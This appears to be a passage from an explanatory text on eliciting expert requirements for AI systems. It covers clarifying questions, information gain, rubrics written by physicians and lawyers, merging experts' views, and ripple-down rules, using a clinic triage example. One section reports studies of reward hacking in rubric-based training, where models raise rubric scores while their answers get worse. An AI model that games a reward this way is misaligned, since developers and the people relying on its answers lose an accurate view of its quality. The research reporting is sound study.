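Saving time can even conflict with a need. A system like LENS might infer from the nurse's interview that the clinic should replace her telephone calls with automatic emails. This would save her an hour, but she would lose what doctors tell her only by telephone. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend treating such proposals as topics for further discussion, which would give her a chance to object.

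### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up an expert's time, and bad ones can make a system perform worse than if it had asked nothing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered questions about financial tables. Only 16% of the questions were ambiguous. The model scored 0.312 out of 1 when it answered directly, but 0.177 when it had to ask for clarification every time. When it could choose, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. A model of the same size scored 0.795 after training that rewarded asking about ambiguous questions and penalised asking about clear ones.

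Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help in software repair. They removed some of the information from bug reports and let a model question a simulated user before a coding agent attempted the repair. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that the report didn't already answer, that were specific to the bug, that the user could answer, and whose answers were likely to help with the repair.

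| Who asked the questions | Faults repaired | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 were about equally successful, differing by three repairs on 250 faults. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, and it recovered three quarters of the success lost because of the missing information. It asked more often for error messages and other direct evidence of the fault, which the agent could use to find the faulty code.

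When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think useless exchanges clutter the information the agent works from. A user can share an error message but probably can't say what order the program's internal components run in. Similarly, the nurse can say what she did with Tuesday's letter but not how much weight the system should give to a patient's age, and if she guesses to be helpful, the guess goes into the specification.

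### Choosing questions by information gain

Some methods use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to calculate in advance how much a question is likely to reveal. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*, their entropy in bits is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A question whose answer is certain has an entropy of 0, and a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit.

Let θ be the thing the interviewer wants to know, *x* a question and *y* the answer. The expected information gain is:

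EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ[H[p(y | θ, x)]]

The first term is the interviewer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the interviewer knew θ. Subtracting it leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing θ.

Suppose the language model is interviewing the nurse to find out what she does with a second letter about the same patient. It assigns equal probability to four answers: she bins the letter, files it with the first, moves the patient up the list or rings the sender.

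| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if θ were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you read the letters? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does a second letter move the patient up? | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Do you do anything besides binning or filing it? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do you find second letters annoying? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third question is best because it rules out half the possibilities whatever she answers. Her answer to the last question is just as hard to predict, but she is equally likely to be annoyed under all four possibilities, so her answer gives no information about what she does.

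*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to the game 20 Questions. Its program has a language model list candidates that fit the answers so far, propose several questions and estimate the gain from each. The program then asks the question with the highest estimated gain and updates the list. On average, this raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask good questions. The program has to check the candidates against earlier answers because even GPT-4o often proposed ones already ruled out.

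The gain from a question depends on whether the person can and will answer it, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the gain for the probability of getting a response. CLARITI's reward for answerable questions addresses the same problem.

Information gain can also serve as a reward in training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle customers' requests. For a question *Q* with answer *A*, the reward is the increase in the log-probability that the model assigns to the customer's true goal *G*:

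R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here *x* is the conversation so far, and dividing by *L*, the length of the goal, keeps long goals from dominating. The trained model raised the agents' success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps to the average conversation. Deng and colleagues had to make the simulated customer reveal details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned high rewards for vague questions.

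Both uses of information gain are better at choosing between known possibilities than at finding omissions. In the example above, the second letter repeats the first in every listed possibility. If it could also be a withdrawal, a question that would reveal this gains no score for doing so, because withdrawals aren't on the list. The training method has a related limitation, since somebody must know the true goal to calculate the reward. An interviewer could take topics from a broad outline and then use information gain to choose the questions within each one.

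### Experts without a finished list

Most of these experiments used simulated users who already knew what they wanted and revealed it when asked. A real expert may not have an answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and answer ten questions on topics such as price, neckline and material. None of them could answer all ten immediately. They stated a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples, and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

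Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who behave this way, starting with a few preferences and forming others only after suitable examples or explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it had five turns of conversation with a shopper instead, the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the product was among the recommendations, but the shopper hadn't learned enough to pick it out.

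*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) found that clarifying questions can backfire with users who don't yet know exactly what they want. Its simulated users begin with a broad wish, such as "a unique tone", and discover what they mean by seeing drafts. When the researchers instructed a Llama model to help users discover their wishes, it mainly asked questions they couldn't answer, and it uncovered less than it had without the instruction. A Qwen model with the same instruction offered concrete options and uncovered more. The researchers also trained models to help users discover their wishes. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, participants were more satisfied and finished sooner with the trained models than with the models they were compared against.

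Unlike someone shopping for a sweater, a nurse who has sorted letters for years can say what she does with duplicates without seeing examples. But on decisions her work has never forced her to make, she is in the shopper's position. She may not know how many weeks of waiting should outweigh a slightly worse complaint until she sees two such patients side by side. The interviewer would do better to show her several pairs than to ask for a number.

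Simulated users can be unrealistic in other ways. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that they ask more questions and are more polite than people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also finds differences in how much users share at a time and how they react to errors. Users in newer simulations have less tidy preferences. In *AcCoRD* (2026), they will relax some preferences if the agent runs into difficulty, and they mention others only when it raises the exact point. But whoever writes the simulation still has to decide those preferences beforehand.

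Not all of these flaws raise the interviewer's score. The client in ReqElicitGym never volunteers a requirement, whereas a real client often would. Recall in real interviews could therefore be higher or lower than these scores. Comparisons between interviewers facing the same client are more reliable, and the gain from the outline was large enough that it would probably persist with a more realistic client.

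There is much less evidence from experts at work. Of these studies, only Sivakumar and colleagues' used experts talking about their own jobs in their own workplace. In that study, people asked the questions and the model read the transcripts. This supports using a model to go through the transcript of the analyst's interview with the nurse, but it provides little evidence about whether to let the model conduct the interview.

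### Suggestions that become requirements

An expert who is asked "Do you need a reminder for overdue letters?" may say yes even if they had never wanted one, because agreeing takes no effort and the suggestion sounds sensible. A language model can produce such suggestions endlessly, so the specification could fill up with requirements that the model suggested and the expert merely failed to reject.

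*Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fits both a hopeful and a worrying interpretation. In the study, 26 students and professionals who use programming software each wrote five requirements for a new program of this kind, and GPT-4o rewrote all 130. Participants said that 43% of the rewrites included something important they had not stated, and they reported factual or logical errors in only 5%.

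The model may have reminded the participants of things they already wanted, or they may have liked the additions when they saw them and concluded that they had wanted them all along. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody recorded beforehand what the participants wanted. The participants also knew that an AI had written the revisions, which could have made them more generous or more critical.

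The ten more experienced participants found six errors in 50 revisions, while the 16 less experienced ones found one error in 80. The model may have made more errors in the experienced participants' requirements, but it is at least as plausible that the less experienced participants overlooked some. If so, the people who most need help stating their requirements are also the least able to reject a bad suggestion.

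Li and colleagues, who developed generative active task elicitation, looked for such an influence and found none. People said yes to each test question about as often after an interview with GPT-4 as after writing their own description. This is reassuring about short interviews that ask for opinions. But the comparison would not detect changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and GPT-4 asked people what they thought rather than proposing requirements for them to accept. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence when people start with no direction of their own.

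The order and form of the questions can limit the problem. The interviewer can let the nurse finish her own account before suggesting anything, and the analyst can mark which requirements she raised herself and which she only accepted. Asking about an invented letter is less leading than proposing a rule. "This letter has been waiting for three weeks. What would you do?" leaves her free to say "nothing", whereas a question about reminders suggests the answer. If she accepts a suggestion, the interviewer can ask when not having it last caused trouble. If she describes a patient who waited too long because a letter sat in a tray, the reminder belongs in the specification. If she can't think of an occasion, the analyst should leave it out until somebody else at the clinic asks for it.

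## Writing expert judgement as a list of criteria

After the interviews, the analyst must put what the nurse said into a form that a program can check. For the database, the analyst would write elementary facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a rubric made of atomic criteria, each testing one thing. AI developers recruit hundreds of physicians, lawyers and bankers to write rubrics, which they use to grade and train language models. Rubrics, like the database method, can work only if experts can break their judgement into elements they can name, so using them tests whether experts can do this.

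### From a task to a score

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe how 182 professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. With a last step for developers who also want to train a model, the process runs as follows:

1. An expert writes a question of the kind that she or her clients would really ask.
2. She lists 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer. Each must test one thing, be objective enough for most readers to agree on, and contain everything a grader needs to know.
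3. She sorts the criteria into six levels of importance, then gives each a whole-number weight between 10 (an answer without this would fail) and −10 (an answer with this would be invalid or harmful).
4. A second expert reviews and edits the rubric, and a program checks that it follows the rules.
5. A language model reads each new answer and decides which criteria it meets.
6. The developers turn these decisions into a score and use it as the reward in training.

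Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, calculate the score of an answer *y* like this:

s(y) = Σ wₖ · v(cₖ, y) ÷ Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion cₖ, and v is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a very bad one can score below 0. During training, the model writes several answers to each task (eight in Tkachenko and colleagues' experiment) and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

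Suppose the clinic's system has to sort a letter and write a note for the clerk who will ring the patient. The letter asks for a routine appointment but mentions that the patient has coughed up blood. The nurse and the analyst agree on this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Puts the letter in the most urgent group | 5 |
| Mentions that the patient has coughed up blood | 3 |
| Points out that the sender asked for a routine appointment | 2 |
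| Offers an appointment within two weeks | 2 |
| Mentions a symptom that is not in the letter | −5 |

The system puts the letter in the most urgent group and writes: "Coughing up blood, although the doctor asked for routine. Offer Thursday. Tell the patient we suspect lung cancer." This note scores 12 ÷ 12 = 1. But no clinic wants a clerk to tell a patient by phone that he may have cancer. The nurse didn't think to forbid it because none of her colleagues would do it. With a penalty of −10 for asking the clerk to pass on a diagnosis, the same note would score 0.17.

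Splitting a judgement into criteria can also lose the connections between its parts. A note that said "Urgent because of the knee pain. Has also coughed up blood" would meet the first two criteria while giving the wrong reason. The rubric checks the urgency and the symptom separately, just as a database that stored a tutorial group's times and rooms separately would not record which room went with which time. The analyst can add a criterion that the note must give the coughed-up blood as the reason for urgency. For a timetable, she can ask one question to find out whether a fact is safe to split, but a clinical judgement may depend on many such connections, and the nurse may not be able to list them.

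Some criteria are easy to write but hard to apply. "Flags the letter if it looks odd" tests one thing, but a grader can't use it without already knowing what looks odd to the nurse. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics and grade answers, then compared their grades with those of five language models. All five models had the most trouble with criteria that relied on a native speaker's implicit sense of the culture.

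Adding up the weights also lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting other criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 expert-written rubrics. They calculated that, in the worst case for each rubric, an answer that failed one core criterion and met all the others kept 95% of the score on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the heavier weights tended to go to the less essential criteria. However, a panel of five simulated experts decided what was essential, and the rubric writers may have had reasons that the panel missed.

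### Rubrics written by physicians

The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how language models answer questions about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 criteria. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians listed, and physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. A smaller part of the test uses 34 consensus criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as sending someone to an emergency department.

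Even when physicians had already validated the criteria, other physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of these physicians. Each case consisted of one answer and one consensus criterion, usually judged by two physicians. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who said yes that often at random would disagree in about 35% of cases. HealthBench's own evaluation measured agreement differently and found that it was between 55% and 75%.

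Language models agree with expert graders about as closely as the experts agree with each other. In PRBench, the agreement between GPT-4.1 and the experts was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the agreement between two experts was 0.59. A developer therefore loses little by using a model to apply the criteria, at least before anyone trains another model to get high grades from it.

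OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests work that clinicians do themselves, such as writing notes and searching for evidence. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that 190 physicians contributed and that the final 525 tasks came from 15,079 candidates. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, others reviewed them, and a third stage settled anything unclear. The weights run from −10 to 10, as in PRBench. The score falls by 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses almost 6 points. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaining marks by writing more, which a list of things to include would otherwise encourage.

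Physicians do not score especially well on these rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians' own answers to the HealthBench Professional tasks, written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for OpenAI's product for clinicians. Tkachenko and colleagues also noticed that human-written answers in the original HealthBench score poorly on its expert rubrics.

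The physicians who wrote the answers may have left things out, as the surgeons did when they taught. A physician asked to list what an ideal answer contains will probably list more than a colleague thinks of while writing one. But the rubrics may also include more than a good answer needs. In one HealthBench task, somebody writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe. Answers from two models included the advice to call an ambulance immediately and use an adrenaline injector if there was one, yet they scored only 0.21 and 0.34 on the physicians' rubric.

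OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. A separate panel of physicians compared answers by physicians with answers by several models, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant highest. This suggests that its high scores are not due only to the rubrics. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and the panel rated a set list of qualities, including completeness. Physicians asked only which answer they would rather give a patient might have chosen differently.

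### What agreement about a rubric leaves out

When the PRBench rubrics were finished, an independent expert read each one and marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. This is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the rubrics left out any criteria.

If a rubric has 17 criteria and the reviewer marks 16 as valid, agreement is 94%. Those 16 cover 80% of what matters if a good answer depends on 20 things, but only 40% if it depends on 40. The reviewer would mark the 17 criteria the same way in both cases. In the terms used for the interviews at eSentire, the 93.9% measures precision and leaves recall unknown.

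Aich and colleagues' experiments show that such a check can miss deleted criteria. The researchers damaged the 60 expert rubrics in several ways, and in one version they deleted about half of the criteria. The simulated experts' average rating of how essential the remaining criteria were held steady. It fell sharply when the researchers rewrote criteria so that an answer could meet them without doing the task well. The simulated experts could identify bad criteria, but they rated only the criteria they were given, so their ratings could not show that others were missing.

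PRBench tries to prevent omissions by instructing experts to write criteria that together cover every aspect of a perfect answer, and by letting the second expert add to the list. This probably helps, but Akyürek and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds. To find out, they would need to ask the reviewer what faults an answer could have and still meet all the criteria.

### Looking for gaps with an answer that passes

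Abdoli and colleagues' definition of a complete rubric implies that any answer that meets all the positive criteria and incurs no penalty must be really good. A single bad answer with full marks therefore proves that the rubric is incomplete. Their experts wrote the positive criteria before seeing any answers, then added penalties for the mistakes each answer contained. A nurse who read the clerk's note would have added the missing penalty. But this method requires an expert to read every answer, and a training run like the one in *Rubricon* produces about 77,000.

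Tkachenko and colleagues automated the search for such answers. *Rubricon* begins by having a language model draft five rubrics for a task, and keeps the one that best separates the answers of a strong model from those of a weak one. It then looks for gaps in several ways. One of them, the completeness probe, has three steps:

1. A model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric.
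2. A second model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, says what a high-quality answer would still need.
3. A third model turns the relevant gaps into new criteria, unless the rubric already covers them.

This works like the counterexample check that exposed the missing rule about directors reviewing their own films. In both, the analyst produces something the specification allows and asks whether it is acceptable. Hiding the rubric from the reviewer is sensible, because someone who has just read the rubric will tend to check the answer against it.

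The reviewer's job is harder in *Rubricon* than in Halpin's check. Halpin's expert had to judge a single row, where any error was visible. A reviewer in *Rubricon* has to notice what a long answer leaves out, which is closer to recall than to recognition. The reviewer is also a language model and may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the rubric.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured the effect by ranking eight models' answers to each task twice, once by the generated rubric and once by one written by experts. An agreement of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures are averages over four sets of tasks, including HealthBench and PRBench.

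| After this step | Agreement with expert rubric | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Adding criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Checking against the wording of the task | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Looking for faults in deliberately weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probe | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

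The completeness probe added 2.7 criteria but raised agreement by only 0.007, and on one of the four sets agreement fell slightly. The search through weak answers helped almost four times as much. One reason may be that when a capable model writes an answer to satisfy a rubric, it also does many sensible things the rubric doesn't mention. It would probably not tell the clerk to announce a cancer diagnosis, so the probe would not expose the missing penalty. A deliberately weak answer is more likely to contain that fault.

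The measure may also understate the benefit. If the probe finds a requirement that the experts forgot, the new criterion can move the generated ranking away from the experts' ranking and lower the probe's score, even though the requirement is real. To judge the probe properly, experts would have to say whether each new criterion matters. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

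Adding criteria can make a rubric worse. In the peanut example, adding four criteria reduced the agreement from 0.61 to 0.42, and removing weak criteria then raised it to 0.93. A single task with eight answers is weak evidence, but the averages in the table also rose when the rubric got shorter.

Sample answers are useful even for writing the first draft of a rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric but only 42.9% with one that it had written from the question alone. When it wrote the rubric after seeing eight sample answers, it was right 66.8% of the time. On a second test, the samples recovered most of the accuracy lost by using a rubric, but GPT-4o still did slightly worse than with no rubric.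 Writing a rubric seems to require past answers, much as the database method requires familiar records.

Shen and colleagues improved the results further by splitting any criterion that more than two of the eight answers met. They repeated this until the model produced no new criteria, which raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. Their full method, which also removes misleading and overlapping criteria, reached 73.3%. An analyst could split criteria with the nurse in the same way. If every note passes "explains the urgency clearly", the analyst could ask the nurse what the best note explains that the others don't.

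### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

A gap in a rubric does limited harm when a developer uses the rubric only to compare models. It is more dangerous when the rubric is used for training, because the model can learn what scores well over thousands of attempts. Several experiments from 2026 found the pattern one would expect from the theorems on incomplete objectives.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied the effects of training a model for clinical consultations. Training raised the model's coverage of what an answer should include by 5 points. However, its appropriateness score, based on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. Two other models compared answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the earlier answers in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna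 preferred them in nearly all pairs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The trained model won when strong judges used the rubric but lost when the same class of judges compared the answers as a whole. The paper attributes this to rubrics that rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised long-windedness, irrelevance and factual errors. Experts who write down what a good answer contains will naturally list things to include. The ways an answer can be bad are harder to list because there are so many.

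In other experiments, the problem came more from the grader than from the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on HealthBench with a cheap model as the grader. The reward went up, but stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric. The grader often gave credit for information that was completely missing from the answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this kind of error by having the training grader and a stronger one mark the same answers every 20 steps. To address it, the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies during training.

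A better grader can correct the second kind of failure but not the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that stronger grading reduced the preference for the untrained model but did not eliminate it. Even a perfect grader would still have given the clerk's note full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs faults in the rubric before training.

All these comparisons relied on AI judges, whose preferences may differ from those of human experts, so they do not establish that experts would prefer the untrained models. However, language models that act as judges are known to favour longer answers, as Abdoli and colleagues note. If training made the answers wordier, the judges preferred the untrained models despite that bias.

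Training on rubrics can also go well, at least by the usual measure. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a model on rubrics from *Rubricon*, and its score on the physicians' rubrics for 500 new HealthBench tasks rose by 20.5%. But a second rubric may share the first one's gaps, and the standard rubric score also improved in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The clinic should therefore keep some letters out of training and ask the nurse which of two notes she would rather give the clerk, without showing her the rubric.

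### Combining several experts' descriptions

So far, one nurse has supplied all the criteria. If the clinic also asks the clerk and the consultant, their lists will conflict. Database designers regularly face this situation, because each department describes the part of the organisation it sees. They draw up a separate schema, or view, for each group and then merge the views. In a 1986 survey of methods for merging views, Carlo Batini, Maurizio Lenzerini and Shamkant Navathe divided the work into preparing the schemas, comparing them to find conflicts, changing them so that they fit together, and merging them.

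The conflicts concern either names or structure. At the clinic, they might look like this:

| Conflict | Example | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (two names for one thing) | The nurse logs a "referral" and the clerk a "request" | Choose one name |
| Homonyms (one name for two things) | "Urgent" means two weeks to the nurse and today to the consultant | Give each meaning its own name |
| Different representations | The nurse writes the sender's name on each letter, while the accounts office keeps a table of doctors | Keep the table and link each letter to it |
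| Different rules | The nurse's log allows one open letter per patient, and the clerk's list allows several | Find out whether several can occur, and if so allow them |

The nurse and the clerk were describing the same letters, so their descriptions can both be true once the analyst has sorted out the names and structures. The merged database can still show each of them the view she is used to.

Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018) wanted to build software that would detect early signs of dementia from the way people use their computers. In *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, they describe asking six experts, including clinical researchers and a cognitive psychologist, which errors indicated which symptoms.

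The experts in the first workshop had trouble agreeing on terms because some, such as "executive function", had slightly different meanings in psychology and medicine. They eventually agreed on a list, but ran out of time before they could connect any of the terms to computer use.

At the second workshop, five of the experts worked in two groups and sorted cards describing possible errors by how much they revealed about dementia. The groups came to different conclusions because one was asking whether an error pointed to one particular impairment and no other, while the other was asking how strongly it pointed to any impairment. When the facilitators noticed this, they brought the groups to a consensus. The conflict came from a homonym, since "important" had two meanings, but nobody could have found it in a list of terms. Writing possible points of agreement on a flip chart often provoked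 new objections.

The last obstacle was that some of the knowledge did not exist. In a questionnaire after the workshops, all the experts agreed that four kinds of behaviour, including opening a series of wrong folders before finding the right document, were strong signs of impairment. But they could not fully explain how computer use relates to dementia, because nobody had studied it enough. Recordings of 33 older people over nine months showed no consistent patterns either. Sutcliffe and colleagues recommend giving experts fictitious patients to diagnose, partly because this avoids arguments about terminology. Their advice is consistent with the evidence that people answer questions about tasks better than abstract questions.

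### Disagreement about what is good

The dementia experts all wanted to answer the same factual question. The nurse and the consultant, however, may agree on every fact about two patients and still disagree about who should be seen first. Renaming things won't settle that disagreement, because the ranking can put only one of the patients first.

Averaging the two experts' weights looks fair but can produce a ranking that neither of them wants. Suppose the nurse gives points only for time spent waiting, and the consultant only for the severity of the complaint:

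| Patient | Nurse's points | Consultant's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average puts C first, although the nurse would have chosen A and the consultant B. Putting C first may be a sensible compromise that both might accept, but it is a third policy, which the clinic should choose deliberately rather than get from a calculation. Leaving out everything the experts dispute is no better, because the rubric would then give no guidance on the hardest cases.

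It is difficult to tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why HealthBench's physicians disagreed. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and the data can't separate differences of opinion about that case from any inconsistency in a single physician's judgements.

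The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians agree about how to answer when the evidence is unclear. The missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would not have settled most of the disputes, but trying takes little effort. If the nurse and the consultant disagree about a letter, the analyst should first ask each of them what else they would want to know about the patient, find it out, and show them the letter again. If they still disagree, more questions won't produce a criterion, and somebody with the authority to set the clinic's policy has to decide.

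## Finding requirements by correcting a working system

The nurse didn't think to forbid a note that tells a patient about a suspected cancer, but she would have objected as soon as she read one. People can often see that an output is wrong even if they never stated the rule it breaks. An analyst can therefore build a rough version of the system early, let the expert try it, and treat her complaints as requirements.

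Software developers call this prototyping. *Prototyping* (Naumann and Jenkins, 1982) presented it as a new paradigm for developing information systems. The usual argument is that people find it easier to say what they dislike about a system in front of them than what they would like in an imaginary one. In *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, a buyer tells an analyst that she can't describe what she needs, "but I'll know it when I see it". The chapter notes that analysts dread hearing this because it suggests that developers will have to guess and users will tell them to try again.

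A prototype reveals only the problems the expert runs into while using it. If the nurse just clicks through the forms of a new database, she may not notice that they have no place for a withdrawn referral. She will notice when she has one to enter, so the analyst should ask her to work through a few weeks of real post.

### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Developers were already interviewing experts to specify AI systems, as the clinic would, in the 1970s and 1980s. They built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to individual cases. For example, Stanford University's MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. A knowledge engineer typically obtained the rules by interviewing the specialist, analysing what she said as she thought aloud, or having her sort cards, then wrote down the results in a form the program could use. According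 to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), developers expected that enough analysis at the start would give them a complete model of the expert's knowledge.

Instead, they ran into what they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts had little time, were sometimes unwilling to help, and could not put everything relevant into words. The organisers of a 1986 workshop on knowledge acquisition planned for about 40 specialists and received about 120 papers.

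Knowledge engineers were doing much the same work as database analysts. *A Synthesis of Research on Requirements Analysis and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques* (Byrd, Cossick and Zmud, 1992) compared the two fields' techniques by the obstacles to communication, who controls the exchange, and what kind of understanding results. It found that many of the processes were almost identical, although researchers in each field seemed unaware of the other. *Requirements Acquisition* (Shaw and Gaines, 1996) drew similar parallels.

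Expert systems were an early trial of database-style elicitation for AI. Knowledge engineers could use the same techniques, but they also had to find out how the expert made each decision, including every circumstance that would change it.

Some of these systems did reach routine use. GARVAN-ES1, from the Garvan Institute in Sydney, added comments to laboratory reports to help family doctors interpret them. But its developers had to keep revising it from 1984 until at least 1989, and Richards reports that the work frustrated both the engineers and the pathologists.

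Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, trace the trouble to how experts explain their decisions. They argue that experts justify a decision and never report how they reached it, which is a strong claim to base on maintaining one system. On their account, the justification varies with the context in which the expert is asked for it. It is accurate in that context but can fail when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule.

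Suppose the analyst asks the nurse why she treated a routine letter as urgent, and she answers, "He's lost ten kilos." This is a good reason to treat the letter differently from other routine letters. But a general rule based on it would also move up a patient who had lost ten kilos on a diet. The nurse didn't mention diets because this patient wasn't on one.

### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's remedy was a method called ripple-down rules, which keeps each justification attached to the case that prompted it. The system starts with few rules or none, and the expert corrects it as she works:

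1. The system reads a case and gives a conclusion.
2. If the expert disagrees, she enters the right conclusion.
3. The system shows her the stored case that led to the rule it has just used.
4. She picks a feature that separates the new case from the stored one.
5. The system adds a rule with that feature as an exception to the rule that went wrong, and stores the new case with it.

Nobody edits or deletes the old rules. Richards illustrates the method with animals, including these three:

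| Animal | Features |
|---|---|
| Frog | croaks, reproduces in water |
| Leopard | black spots, growls, suckles its young |
| Toad | croaks, black spots, short back legs, reproduces in water |

The system has no conclusion for the frog, so the expert adds rule 1, that an animal that croaks is a frog. The leopard doesn't croak, so she adds rule 2, which the system tries only when rule 1 fails: an animal with black spots is a leopard. When the toad arrives, it croaks, and rule 1 calls it a frog. The system then shows her the stored frog. The toad differs from it in having black spots and short back legs, and she might choose the legs. The system attaches rule 3 to rule 1 as an exception. Written out in full, the three rules are now:

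- Rule 1: croaks ∧ ¬short back legs → frog
- Rule 2: ¬croaks ∧ black spots → leopard
- Rule 3: croaks ∧ short back legs → toad

The expert entered only one feature for each rule. The other conditions come from where the rules sit in relation to each other.

The new rule can't undo a stored decision. If *c* is the stored case and *x* the new one, the added condition *q* must be true of *x* and false of *c*, so the system still classifies the frog as a frog. The leopard never reaches rule 3 because it doesn't croak. But the rule can change the conclusion for animals that the system classified correctly and did not store. If the expert had chosen black spots instead of short legs, the system would classify a croaking frog with black spots as a toad until she corrected that too.

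As in Halpin's counterexample check, the expert answers a question about a particular case, but this one comes from her daily work, so the analyst doesn't have to invent it. She also has a second case to compare it with, which makes the question easier. The nurse may well be able to say how Tuesday's letter differs from an ordinary one, even though she can't define an odd letter. Gruber (1991) had a similar aim in *Interactive Acquisition of Justifications*. He proposed turning questions about why an example is right into "what" questions, which the techniques of the time handled better.

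### Two thousand rules from corrections

The method's first routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that a chemical pathology registrar built about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of them before the system went into use. The laboratory issued some 500 reports a day and provided comments on about 100, which a pathologist checked. An early account, *Ripple down rules*, describes correcting the system as a minor daily task for the expert. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

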